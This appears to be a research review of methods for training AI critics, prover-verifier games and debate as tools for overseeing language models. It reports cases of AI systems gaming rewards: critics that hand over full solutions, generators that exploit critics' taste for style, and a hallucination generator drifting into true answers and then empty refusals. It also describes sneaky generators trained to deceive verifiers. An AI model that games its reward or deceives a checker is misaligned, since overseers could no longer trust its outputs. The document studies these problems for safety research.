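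Xi and colleagues tested three versions of the revision reward on school arithmetic problems with a 3-billion-parameter model. One version rewarded the critic when the revision was right, and another rewarded the change in correctness from the first answer to the revision. Both made the critic too cautious, so it spoiled fewer right answers but fixed few additional wrong ones. The two rewards probably had similar effects because a critique can't change whether the first answer was right, so subtracting the first answer's correctness doesn't change which critique earns the highest reward.

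The third version gave a reward of 1 for correcting a wrong answer, 0.2 for keeping a right one and 0 for a wrong revision. This made the critic too aggressive, as expected from the accounting rule. When the critic spoils a right answer, it loses only a fifth of the reward for fixing a wrong one, although both count equally towards accuracy. If the generator is right on a share p of questions, the critic therefore gains reward by objecting whenever (1 − p)g is larger than 0.2ph.

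Critique-RL splits the training into two stages. In the first, the critic gets a reward only if its verdict on the original answer is right, and the revision doesn't count. The second stage adds the revision reward, keeps a smaller reward for the verdict, and penalises the critic for moving too far from its first-stage behaviour. (The paper gives the weight of the verdict reward as 0.2 in one place and 0.9 in another.)

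The table shows results for a generator and critic with 7 billion parameters each. The benchmarks are MATH (competition problems), GSM8K (school arithmetic) and AQuA (multiple-choice algebra). The researchers had already trained the generator to follow critiques.

| Test | No critic | Critic trained with CTRL | Critic trained with Critique-RL | Right verdicts, CTRL and Critique-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
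| MATH | 45.7% | 53.9% | 58.4% | 71.4%, 85.2% |
| GSM8K | 75.7% | 81.4% | 87.7% | 83.4%, 90.4% |
| AQuA | 63.4% | 65.0% | 65.8% | 71.7%, 78.1% |

The critic's verdicts improved more than the final answers on MATH and AQuA, so a critic that recognises an error often can't get it fixed. The separate first stage contributed less than the paper's argument implies. When the researchers skipped that stage for the smaller model but kept the verdict reward in the second, accuracy fell by only 1.0 point on MATH and 2.8 on AQuA.

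During the second stage, right-to-wrong changes became rarer and wrong-to-right changes more common. The paper plots both as training curves for the smaller model instead of reporting final rates, but the larger model's totals allow rough bounds. On GSM8K, the critic must have fixed at least about half of the wrong answers and spoiled no more than 16% of the right ones.

Xi and colleagues also report that GPT-4o, shown the solutions, judged the verdict to be right in 96.2% of a sample of 600 critiques. However, they drew the whole sample from cases in which the critic had helped turn a wrong answer into a right one, which excludes every false alarm and every error the critic missed. The 78% to 90% in the table is a better guide to how often the larger critic's verdict is right. A critic can also reach the right verdict but name a fault that doesn't exist, which is what meta-verification checks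 for.

### Advice during a task

The critics in CTRL and Critique-RL review only finished answers. An agent is a model that works through a task in steps, such as web searches, and it may go wrong early. Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026), in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, trained a critic called Caddie to advise an agent while it works. During training, they paused the agent at a random step and had the critic write 16 pieces of advice. The agent continued from that step with each piece, and the critic was rewarded when the agent completed the task.

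Both models had 4 billion parameters. The main test was MuSiQue, whose questions require two to four linked facts. In one setting the agent searched 20 passages supplied with the question, and in the other it searched Wikipedia. After training, the agent decided when to ask for advice, up to three times per question.

| Generator and critic | Supplied passages | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained generator, no critic | 21.6% | 10.4% |
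| Untrained generator, untrained critic | 23.3% | 16.1% |
| Untrained generator, trained critic | 46.9% | 21.1% |
| Trained generator, no critic | 49.7% | 19.7% |
| Trained generator, critic trained with the untrained generator | 51.7% | 24.4% |
| Trained generator, critic trained with the trained generator | 63.6% | 23.4% |

When passages were supplied, the trained generator scored slightly higher than the untrained generator with a trained critic. The 2.8-point difference could be due to chance, but the trained generator also has the advantage of not needing a second model. On Wikipedia, the untrained generator with the critic scored higher, although the trained generator had been trained only on supplied passages.

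The two kinds of training worked best together. After the generator stopped improving, the researchers trained a new critic with it. With supplied passages, this critic added 13.88 points, while the critic trained with the original generator added only 2, so the new critic had apparently learned to help with the mistakes that remained. On Wikipedia, where it had not been trained, the new critic did no better than the older one.

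Xi and colleagues found a much larger advantage for critics over direct training. On MATH, their directly trained generator scored 49.8%, while the original generator with a trained critic scored 58.4%. But direct training had added only 4 points, and a method that trains a model to correct its own answers reached 56.5%. A critic's advantage therefore depends heavily on how well the direct training works.

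They also compared the critic with voting at an equal number of calls. An answer, a critique and a revision take three calls, and a vote over three answers from the directly trained generator scored 52.4%. With twelve calls, a vote over four revised answers scored 65.9%, compared with 56.8% for a vote over twelve unrevised ones. Criticism clearly beat voting alone here, unlike in most of the comparisons with untrained critics, but the weak direct training may also have weakened the voting baseline.

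### Which critique deserves the credit

A reward for the final answer doesn't show which part of a critique helped, or whether any of it did, which researchers call the credit assignment problem. Xie and colleagues first tried a standard method that trains a second network to predict the reward while the critic is still writing. The predictions were unstable, perhaps because a critique's value depends on how its parts fit together. Comparing whole critiques in a group avoids the need for these predictions, but gives every word in a critique the same credit. If a critique contains one useful suggestion and one false alarm, training can reinforce both.

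Comparing critiques within a group helps separate the critique's effect from the generator's ability. All the critiques in a group concern the same draft and go to the same generator, so differences in the results come from the critiques and from chance.

Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MADA-RL*, used a different comparison. Three small generators answer a mathematics problem, and critics read their answers and write new ones. Apart from a small adjustment for length, a critic's score is

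2 × (1 if its answer is right, otherwise 0) − 2 × (the share of generators that were right)

If two of three generators are right, a correct critic scores 0.67 and a wrong one −1.33. If no generator is right, a correct critic scores 2. The aim is to give the most credit for correcting wrong answers.

In theory, it is unclear whether this subtraction helps. Polezhaev and colleagues, who considered a similar reward, point out that in the simplest form of reinforcement learning, subtracting a number that doesn't depend on the critic's output leaves the expected update unchanged. It can still reduce noise or affect more complicated methods. With MADA-RL, average accuracy on five mathematics tests rose from 39.9% to 41.9%. Two other versions of the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, trained directly on much more data, scored 43.1% and 44.3%.

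A critic can also earn its reward by solving the problem itself. When Polezhaev and colleagues trained critics on mathematics, it took only a few hundred steps for the critics to start writing out solutions for the generator to follow. The reward favours this because a generator may misapply general advice, but it only has to copy a complete solution. Such a critic's success is therefore weak evidence that it can find faults.

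CTRL and Critique-RL could have the same problem, because their tasks also contain everything needed to solve them. CTRL's prompt forbids direct solutions, but one sample critique specifies the algorithm and data structure to use. A critic can less easily supply the whole solution in advance when tasks require searching. Even on these tasks, Caddie's advice sometimes included the final answer once the agent had found the evidence.

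### Using a critic with other generators

A trained critic would be more useful if it also worked with models that weren't part of its training, including commercial models that outsiders can't train. The results are encouraging but uneven.

With supplied passages, Caddie raised the scores of three larger generators by 9 to 13 points, although it was trained only with the 4-billion-parameter one. Kimi K3, a far larger model, scored 38.6% without a critic, 30.2% as its own critic and 51.0% with Caddie as the critic. With Wikipedia instead of supplied passages, two of the three larger generators gained less than 1 point.

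CTRL's critic raised the share of CodeContests problems that GPT-4o solved from 20.6% to 23.0% after one round and 25.5% after five. On LiveCodeBench, the trained critic raised GPT-4o's score from 32.3% to 33.4%, but an untrained copy of the same critic raised it to 35.4%. In Xi and colleagues' experiments, a 7-billion-parameter critic raised a 72-billion-parameter generator's score on 500 mathematics problems from 79.1% to 80.3%.

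Polezhaev and colleagues also tested Caddie on new kinds of tasks. A critic trained on Wikipedia searches raised a 27-billion-parameter generator's success rate on retail customer-service tasks from 50.3% to 58.1%. With an untrained Kimi K3 critic, the rate reached 59.7%, so the gain doesn't show that training was necessary. On difficult web-search questions, the critic trained on Wikipedia searches raised the generator's score from 48.8% to 49.8%, while one trained with supplied passages lowered it to 44.5%. These test sets had only 40 and 64 tasks, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

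### Tasks without automatic tests

No program can check whether a story is good or a research report is complete. For such tasks, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, used a judge model to provide the reward. If the judge scored only the revision, the critic would get credit even for improvements the generator made on its own. Their judge therefore reads the instruction, draft, critique and revision, and checks whether the critique identified a real weakness, whether the generator acted on it, and whether that aspect of the text improved.

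This reward depends on what the generator can do. In one example, a 32-billion-parameter critic proposed a coordinated redesign of a martial-arts story, but an 8-billion-parameter generator made only isolated changes. A smaller critic proposed adding a rival and strengthening the mentor's role, and the generator made most of those changes. The judge had rated the larger critic's feedback higher when given only the feedback.

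The researchers also tested whether the content of the trained critic's feedback mattered. On WritingBench, a set of writing tasks, first drafts scored 72.3. Revising without a critique raised the score to 73.3, and revising with a critique of a different text gave 72.9. Revising with the critique written for that draft gave 75.1, so a second attempt explains only part of the gain.

Kim and colleagues then trained the generator to prefer its revisions over its drafts. They retrained the critic on the improved generator's drafts and repeated the cycle, for three rounds in all. The two models cooperate, unlike in adversarial training, where the generator is rewarded for errors that the critic misses. Writing without a critic, the final generator scored 76.7, compared with 76.0 for the generator from a run that trained the critic only once. In a blind comparison on 50 prompts, at least two of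 three student judges preferred the final generator's text 36 times and the other generator's text 5 times.

Critics trained for other generators were less useful, raising the same generator's score to only 74.6 and 75.1. An untrained critic with 120 billion parameters raised it to 75.4. The reported margins of error cover repeated outputs from each trained model but not repeated training runs, so differences of less than a point may not be reliable. The scores measure writing quality, which can improve without the text becoming more accurate.

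Factual text is harder to check than code but easier than creative writing, because a critic can compare claims with documents but has no complete set of tests. In *Improving Model Factuality with Fine-grained Critique-based Evaluator*, Yiqing Xie and colleagues (2024) trained a critic called FENCE to judge one claim at a time against documents from search and other tools, and to explain each verdict. FENCE learned from public datasets of claims with known verdicts, which the researchers expanded with written critiques and more source documents, so its training rewarded accurate judgements rather than successful revisions.

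The researchers then used FENCE to build training data for a generator. The generator wrote several answers to each question, and FENCE scored and revised them. FENCE avoided adding obscure facts, because training a generator to state facts it hasn't learned may also teach it to guess. The researchers trained the generator to prefer the revised answers with the highest scores.

FActScore splits biographies into short claims and checks how many of them Wikipedia supports. Training Llama-3-8B on data prepared with the critic FENCE raised its share of supported claims by 14.45%, about 7% more than the best earlier training method did. The trained model answers without a critic, so the result supports using critics to prepare training data but doesn't measure how well FENCE would work in a critique loop.

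## Training experiments: critics and generators trained as opponents

A critic learns from the errors in its training data, most of which are mistakes that models happened to make. Suppose 95 of every 100 wrong solutions contain an obvious slip and the other five contain a subtle one. A critic that catches only the obvious slips still detects 95% of errors, so more training on the same data will barely improve it. The subtle errors it misses matter more as generators make fewer obvious ones. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, argue that a fixed set of errors can't keep up with this change.

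Critics can also reward good style instead of good reasoning. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained models to get high scores from critics that grade each step of a solution. On competition mathematics problems, the scores rose above 0.9, close to the maximum, while fewer than 4% of the answers were right.

In adversarial training, a sneaky generator earns rewards for writing errors that the critic misses, and the critic then trains on those errors. As the critic improves, the generator has to find less obvious errors. This helps only if the errors are real and the critic learns to detect them by checking the reasoning.

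### The prover-verifier game

Anil, Zhang and colleagues worked out the theory in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021). Their prover acts as the generator and their verifier as the critic. In one task, the verifier must determine whether an image contains a blue plus sign, but it can look at only part of the image. The prover sees the whole image and sends a message about where to look. Unlike judged debate, the game has no second debater to argue the other side.

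The verifier's payoff depends on giving the right answer, while the prover's depends on getting the verifier to say "yes", even if that answer is wrong. If the image contains a blue plus, both players benefit from an honest message. If it doesn't, the prover can gain only by deceiving the verifier.

Each player's loss is −log p, where p is the probability the verifier gives to that player's target answer. Suppose the verifier gives 80% to "yes", the prover's target. If "yes" is right, both players have a loss of 0.22. If "no" is right, the prover's loss is still 0.22, but the verifier's is 1.61.

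A useful verifier has two properties. It is complete if some prover can always convince it when the answer is "yes", and sound if no prover can trick it into saying "yes" when the answer is "no". Training may settle at an equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing its strategy alone. Whether that equilibrium is useful depends on who commits to a strategy first and when the players see the question:

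- If the verifier commits first and sees the question afterwards, the prover can tailor its messages to the verifier's rule. The verifier's best choice is therefore a rule that only true claims can satisfy, such as saying "yes" only if there is a blue plus at the location in the message. If such a rule exists, every equilibrium is complete and sound.
- If the prover commits first, its best choice is to send messages that reveal nothing. Suppose half of the images contain a blue plus. If the messages gave the answer away, the verifier might put 99% on "yes" for half of the images and 1% for the rest, and the prover's average loss would be 2.31. With uninformative messages, the verifier would put 50% on every image, and the prover's loss would be only 0.69.
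- If both commit at once, before seeing the question, a complete and sound rule is an equilibrium. But so is a verifier that ignores every message, because neither player can start a useful exchange alone.
- If the verifier sees the question before it commits, it can adopt "always say yes" or "always say no", whichever is right for that question. It then has no need to check a proof.

In the experiments, Anil and colleagues updated the two players in turn. The prover learned to send the location of the blue plus, or of the most convincing patch if there was none, and the verifier learned to check that spot. The researchers then froze the verifier and kept training the prover against it. The verifier still rejected every false claim, and it rejected about 99% when they optimised the messages directly. A verifier whose training partner had always been honest rejected none. (The paper mostly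 calls these figures precision, but a verifier that accepts every true claim can't have a precision of zero. The captions of its tables call them specificity, the share of false claims rejected, which makes more sense.)

### Helpful and sneaky generators

A plus sign is much easier to check than a written argument. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, tried a version of the game at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family and school arithmetic problems. One generator worked under two instructions, either to solve the problem or to write a convincing solution with a subtle flaw. In the main experiment, the critic had only a thousandth of the generator's training compute. Each round had two stages:

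1. The critic trained on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions and learned to give the right ones higher scores.
2. The generator trained against this critic. The helpful role required solutions that were right and convincing, and the sneaky role required solutions that were wrong and convincing.

The next round started again with the original models, but the new critic's training data included solutions from the earlier generators.

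The reward depended first on how persuasive the critic found a solution. If the critic scored a solution below average, the generator received −1 whether the solution was right or wrong. If the critic scored it 0.7 above average, the generator received +0.7 if the answer suited its role and −0.7 if it didn't.

The sneaky solutions became harder to spot. An early one, for a problem about lemonade, rambles about the seller's relatives. A later one makes a single arithmetic error. The problem asks how much each of two flatmates owes for painting 1,150 square feet, when a gallon of paint costs $50 and covers 400 square feet. The solution gives 1,150/400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it rounds up to four gallons rather than three and charges each flatmate $100 instead of $75.

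The critics also became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues trained new sneaky generators against the critic from each round, using three rewards. After the first round, none of the attacks succeeded within 8,000 training steps when the critic had a hundredth of the generator's compute. When it had a thousandth, two of the three could still fool it until the fifth round.

An opponent that hasn't been trained against the verifier is a weaker test. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended wrong answers to hard science questions, with a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the verifier. Sonnet succeeded in 6.1% of 198 runs, and in 9.1% when the prompt added that the verifier was a smaller model. A generator trained against Haiku might succeed much more often.

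### Human checkers and the loss of accuracy

Kirchner and colleagues wanted to train a generator whose solutions people could check. When they trained one only to get the right answer, its solutions became long and then largely unintelligible. Contractors, who had 45 seconds per solution, became slower and less accurate at judging them.

Training against the small critic avoided this. In the main human experiment, 75 contractors made about 16,000 judgements. They judged the helpful generator's solutions faster and more accurately in later rounds. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's and were correct much more often.

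The evidence that later sneaky solutions also fooled people more often is weaker. It comes from a pilot in which ten contractors saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue could explain why their accuracy fell.

Training a generator to write checkable solutions made it less accurate than training it only to be right, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the helpful generator's accuracy at 60%, compared with 80% for the one trained only to be right. For every 100 answers, a checker would have to reject half of the helpful generator's 40 errors to match the 20 that the other generator makes unchecked, and the user would still have 20 fewer right answers. The comparison may exaggerate the loss, because Kirchner and colleagues required a single text to be both the generator's working and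 its explanation.

### Separating solving from explaining

Kim and Lee used separate models to solve problems and to make the solutions checkable. They trained the solver only to get the right answer, then kept it fixed. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's working in a form that a small critic can check. In its faithful role, the translator must keep the solver's answer. In its sneaky role, it sees the correct answer and writes a convincing argument for a different one.

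The experiment used Llama-2-7B as the solver and translator and a 1.5-billion-parameter model as the critic. On 1,024 school arithmetic problems, the solver scored 57.0% alone and 56.9% after translation, while a single generator trained in the ordinary game scored 22.3%. In the second round, the sneaky translator needed more training steps to fool the critic, which suggests the critic had improved.

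The accuracy result follows almost directly from the design, because the translator is rewarded for copying the solver's answer and did so 99.8% of the time. Kim and Lee did not test the harder question of whether people can check the translations. They also suggest that the ordinary game scored low partly because its generator could not reason before writing its proof. The solver still gets 43% of problems wrong, and the faithful translator has to explain those answers too. Its reward discourages highly convincing explanations of wrong answers, but readers may still find some of them persuasive.

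### Self-Play Critic

In the prover-verifier experiments, the verifier scores whole solutions. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025, *SPC*) instead trained a critic, Self-Play Critic, to judge one step at a time. The critic and its opponent, a "sneaky generator", both started as copies of Qwen2.5-7B.

Both first learned from PRM800K, a set of mathematical solutions in which people had marked each step right or wrong. The sneaky generator practised turning correct steps into incorrect ones, using five types of error that included faulty calculations and misread conditions. The critic practised writing short critiques that ended in a verdict. The game itself needs no further human marking, and each turn works as follows:

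1. A third model, the solver, writes a correct solution to a problem.
2. The sneaky generator takes one step from it and rewrites that step with an error.
3. The solver continues several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. The altered step enters the game only if the solver reaches the right answer at least 75% of the time from the original and never from the altered version.
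4. The critic reads the problem, the solution so far and the altered step, and rules on whether the step is correct.
5. If the critic catches the error, it gets +1 and the sneaky generator gets −1. If it misses the error, the rewards are reversed.

If the solver made four attempts from each step, for example, it would have to succeed at least three times from the original and fail all four times from the altered version. This test removes harmless changes, and the sneaky generator gets a negative reward for steps that fail the test. When the researchers left those steps out of its training, the share of its steps that made the solver fail fell from 21.5% before any game training to 12.1%.

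But the test measures whether a step harms the solver, which isn't quite the same as whether the step is false. A true but confusing step could pass the test, and a false step could fail it if the solver noticed the error and recovered.

A critic trained only on altered steps could win every time by objecting to everything, so the training data also included correct steps. If half of the steps are correct, a critic that always objects gets +1 as often as −1, averaging zero.

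### Keeping the opponents evenly matched

The first round of the game raised the critic's accuracy on ProcessBench from 70.8% to 76.8%. ProcessBench contains solutions from 12 language models, in which people marked the natural errors. Chen and colleagues tested the critic on equal numbers of correct and incorrect steps.

When the researchers matched the improved critic with the improved sneaky generator for a second round, the critic's accuracy fell to 72.0%. The sneaky generator had won only 13.2% of these games. The researchers suspect overfitting and compare the critic to a chess player who faces only weak opponents. They then matched the improved sneaky generator with the original critic, and the generator won 32.5% of games. Training the original critic on the data from this match and the first round raised its accuracy to 77.7%.

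Most of the gain therefore came from the first round, and a badly matched second round eliminated nearly all of it. The final sneaky generator was no better at fooling the original critic than the previous version, with a win rate of 30.3%. The researchers stopped after two rounds, so it isn't clear whether more rounds would keep producing better critics.

Results on two other sets separate detected errors from false alarms. These sets are the test portion of PRM800K and DeltaBench, a collection of long solutions by reasoning models.

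| Test | Errors detected, before and after the game | False alarms on correct steps, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | 74.2% to 76.9% | 32.2% to 25.2% |
| DeltaBench | 64.0% to 52.8% | 54.1% to 31.8% |

On PRM800K, the critic detected more errors and raised fewer false alarms. On DeltaBench, it raised far fewer false alarms but also detected fewer errors, and by the end it missed nearly half of the errors. After the game, the ratio of detections to false alarms was 3.1 on PRM800K and 1.7 on DeltaBench, both well below the 4.8 that the hypothetical generator with 80% accuracy needed.

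### Using the critic to guide a search

False alarms can do less damage when the critic intervenes during a solution, because if the solver rewrites a correct step, the new version may often be correct too. Chen and colleagues had the critic check each step as the solver wrote it, and the solver rewrote any rejected step up to five times.

They tested this on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and AIME 2024, which has 30 harder ones.

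| Solver and test | One answer | Vote over five | One answer with critic | Vote over five with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | 47.0% | 55.6% | 54.5% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, MATH500 | 78.0% | 82.0% | 83.0% | 85.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH500 | 87.7% | 92.2% | 92.3% | 94.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME | 4.3% | 3.3% | 5.6% | 6.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, AIME | 14.4% | 16.7% | 17.7% | 23.3% |
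| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME | 53.8% | 70.0% | 52.6% | 73.3% |

On MATH500, a single critic-guided answer scored about the same as a vote over five unguided answers. Guiding all five answers and then voting scored highest for every solver, but it also used far more compute, because the critic read every step and the solver rewrote many of them. A vote over more unguided answers might have closed some of the gap.

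The AIME gains are too small to support firm conclusions. Guiding the vote helped Llama solve one more problem, Qwen two more and the DeepSeek reasoning model one more. The critic did not improve the DeepSeek model's single answers.

The researchers also combined voting with a critic of the same size trained only on PRM800K's fixed examples. Self-Play Critic scored 0.6 to 2.4 points higher on MATH500. The researchers did not run the search with the version of their critic from before self-play, so it is unclear how much of that lead came from training against an opponent.

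### Deciding whether an error is real

A generator trained to write errors that the critic misses can get past the critic by writing something true instead. If the training data label that statement false, the critic was right to accept it but learns to raise false alarms. Self-Play Critic uses the solver's failures to check that the generator's errors are real, and other methods use different checks.

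Juneja and colleagues compare the numbers, wording and sequence of operations in each altered step with those in a reference solution. Their sneaky generator gets a reward of +1 for an error that the critic misses, 0 for one it catches and −1 for a step that is still correct. Half of the critic's training data are correct steps. The rest are errors from current and earlier versions of the sneaky generator, so that the critic can still detect old kinds of error as it learns to detect new ones.

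They report that their critic raised solvers' accuracy by an average of 3.4 points more than the best existing critic did. That figure may be too high. For one solver, they give the existing critic's average as 72.6%, but its five scores average 79.9%. Simple averages of the published mathematics scores give a lead of 1.8 to 2.9 points across the four solvers. On MATH500, which resembles the training problems, the adversarial critic matched the existing one or did slightly worse. Most of its advantage came from less familiar problems, where training against an opponent that keeps inventing errors should help most.

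Factual claims are harder to check automatically. In *Hallucination Self-Play*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a generator to answer questions about documents with claims that the documents don't support, and trained a critic to detect those claims. The critic checks each claim ten times. If it flags the claim in a fraction r of those checks, the generator's reward is 1 − r, but the reward is zero if the critic never flags the claim. For example, the reward for a claim flagged three times out of ten is 0.7.

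The generator soon began giving true answers, which earned high rewards because the critic seldom called them hallucinations. The researchers then rewarded only answers that left out the known correct answer or named a person, place or thing found in neither the question nor the documents. The generator switched to refusals and empty remarks, which also leave out the correct answer, so the researchers penalized those. According to the paper, the resulting small critics matched or outperformed some advanced models.

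These methods use the sneaky generator only for training. Two other methods train the generator that will write the answers. In *RLAC* (2025), the critic names a requirement that an answer probably fails, and an outside validator decides whether it does. The generator learns to meet such requirements, and the validator can expose the critic's false alarms. In *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (2025), the critic scores each part of a solution, and the generator is rewarded for those scores and for correct final answers. The paper reports that two small reasoning models gained 7.3 and 10.0 points on AIME 2024, which is about two and three more problems solved.

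### Critics that learn shortcuts

Even if every label is right, a critic may learn to recognise who wrote a solution instead of judging whether it is correct. In Kirchner and colleagues' game, helpful solutions are mostly right and sneaky ones mostly wrong, so the critic could use any difference in style between them to predict which solutions are correct.

To test for this, they trained a very small classifier to tell the two kinds of solution apart. Its AUROC came close to 1 (perfect separation) in the first round but stayed near 0.5 (chance) in the last, so the critic could no longer rely on style. This fits the reward's emphasis on persuasiveness, which pushes both roles towards whatever the critic finds convincing. Under another reward, which gave priority to whether a solution was right or wrong, the two styles stayed easy to separate and the critic did not become steadily harder to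 fool.

*Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game* (2025) addresses the same problem in a contest between helpful and misleading critics, giving both identical prompts so that their style doesn't reveal which is which.

In *TraceForge*, Wang (2026) trained a generator to imitate the reasoning traces (the step-by-step text before an answer) of a family of models, and a critic to tell real traces from imitations. When the critic was smaller than the generator, it found shortcuts within a few hundred training steps, and its verdicts gave the generator nothing to learn from. Ordinary testing did not reveal the problem because the critic scored well on pairs it had not seen. Those pairs probably contained the same giveaways as the training pairs. Wang's solution was to use a critic at least as large as the generator.

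This critic judges whether a trace is genuine, so the result may not apply to critics that judge whether claims are true. Kirchner and colleagues found nearly the opposite for arithmetic. Training worked when the critic had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the generator's compute. A critic the same size as the generator did not become more robust, perhaps because the sneaky generator could predict its mistakes, and a critic with a ten-thousandth of the generator's compute made training unstable. They did not rule out poor training settings as the cause.

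### Invented errors and natural ones

A critic could also become good at catching errors that only its opponent makes. Tsui found with planted errors that success on artificial mistakes can greatly overstate how well a model catches real ones. ProcessBench contains natural errors, so Self-Play Critic's gain on it is good evidence that training on invented errors can transfer. Its lower detection rate on DeltaBench suggests that the transfer is weaker for the long solutions of reasoning models, which were not part of the self-play training.

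Making invented errors more realistic may not be enough. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) describes training models to correct errors inserted into worked multiplications. The inserted errors covered nearly all the kinds of mistake the models made themselves, and often matched them exactly, but the models still did not learn to correct their own mistakes. The experiment tested self-correction without an opponent or a separate critic, so it doesn't rule out the adversarial approach, but it does mean that a critic that succeeds on realistic invented errors still needs to be tested on natural ones.

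## Judge experiments: do critiques and debates help someone decide?

In a critique loop, the critic's objections go back to the generator. They can also go to a judge (a person or another model) who decides whether the answer is right. The answer then stays unchanged, and the measure of success is the judge's accuracy.

The accounting rule still applies if the judge gives a verdict both before and after the critique. The fix and harm rates then measure changed verdicts instead of changed answers.

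Like a critic, a judge can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. Suppose a solution has a faulty subtraction in step 2, but the critic objects to step 5, which is sound. A judge who trusts the critic will reject the solution and be scored as correct. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) points out that most experiments record only the verdict, so they can't show whether judges found the real flaw.

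### Critics for human reviewers

Recchia and colleagues report that people who saw critiques from Saunders and colleagues' 2022 models found about 50% more flaws in summaries than people working alone. Saunders and colleagues also found that models could recognise flaws they did not put into words, so a critic may detect that an answer is bad without reporting any flaws.

OpenAI extended this work to code with CriticGPT, a critic from the GPT-4 family. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as a code reviewer would. The contractors had access to a critic and were asked to check that it missed each bug at least once in three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered program. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these rankings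 and trained CriticGPT to score well on it. The rankings were more consistent because the contractors knew where the bugs were. Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse.

For comparison, other contractors reviewed the same kind of code without help. They had a median of five years of Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each program. Both CriticGPT and an untrained ChatGPT critic caught many more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. Raters preferred the model's critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs and 63% of the time on natural errors. The researchers think the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and partly because they didn't know some of the libraries.

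The inserted bugs resemble CriticGPT's training data, which gives it an advantage, while the natural errors favour human reviewers because a person had already caught them. Because every program in both test sets had a known bug, the results don't show how often CriticGPT would have persuaded a reviewer to reject correct code.

### Bugs caught and bugs invented

The more problems a critique lists, the more likely it is to include the real one, and the more likely it is to include a false alarm. McAleese and colleagues built a search that lets a developer choose the balance. CriticGPT's critiques quote passages of the program and comment on each. The search makes the critic quote a passage, samples four continuations, keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, and makes the critic quote another passage. After four rounds it has 28 candidate critiques, and it picks the one with the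 highest value of

reward score + weight × number of highlighted passages

Suppose a short critique has two highlighted passages and a reward score of 1.0, and a long one has five and a score of 0.5. With a weight of 0.1 per highlight, the short critique ranks higher, at 1.2 to 1.0. With a weight of 0.3, the long one ranks higher, at 2.0 to 1.6. A higher weight therefore favors critiques with more highlights, which catch more real bugs but also report more invented ones. The researchers did not know which balance would be best for training a model on the resulting reviews.

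People could improve on this trade-off by checking the critic's work, in effect doing meta-verification. When contractors started from CriticGPT's critique, they often deleted comments and less often added their own. Their reviews were more thorough than those of people working alone, but contained more invented bugs. Compared with CriticGPT's own reviews, they were about as thorough and contained fewer invented bugs.

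The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that one contractor had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a second contractor who read the critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave such answers a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. The 24% figure also means that about three quarters of CriticGPT's objections were false alarms or too minor to matter much.

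These models are now several generations old, so their exact scores are only of historical interest. Later experiments kept the basic setup but often replaced the human reviewer with a weaker model or let the generator reply to its critic.

### Early debates and hidden texts

In most debate experiments, researchers assign one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one. The usual baseline is consultancy, in which a single adviser argues to the judge for the right answer half the time and a wrong one the other half.

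Three studies shaped the field: *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* by Julian Michael and colleagues (2023), *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* by Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024), and *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* by Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024).

| Study | Task | Judge | What only the debaters could see | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
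| Michael, 2023 | Questions about short stories | People | The story | Debates between people beat consultancy, but debates between copies of GPT-4 did not |
| Khan, 2024 | Questions about short stories | People and weaker models | The story | Debate helped both kinds of judge, and more persuasive debaters helped more |
| Kenton, 2024 | Reading, mathematics, code, logic and images | Weaker models | The text in the reading task, nothing in the others | Debate generally beat consultancy, but without a hidden text it did not consistently beat a judge answering alone |

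Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge, like the debaters, can read the passage. Part of debate's early success may therefore have come from debaters quoting evidence the judge lacked, much as a search engine gives a critic new information, rather than from better checking of arguments.

### Human judges and their prior beliefs

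Outside the laboratory, judges often already have an opinion. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge claims such as "homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks". In the debates, two copies of GPT-4o argued over three rounds, one that the claim was true and the other that it was false. Both could cite reference sources, and the judge could question them. In the consultancy sessions, a single copy argued for a randomly chosen side.

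Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. The paper's abstract reports a 15.2% improvement for judges with mainstream beliefs, but this is the difference between their final scores after debate and after consultancy. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9 points and that of sceptics by 7.0. Sceptics also improved after consultancy, so their final scores were only 4.7 points higher with debate, a difference that could be due to chance.

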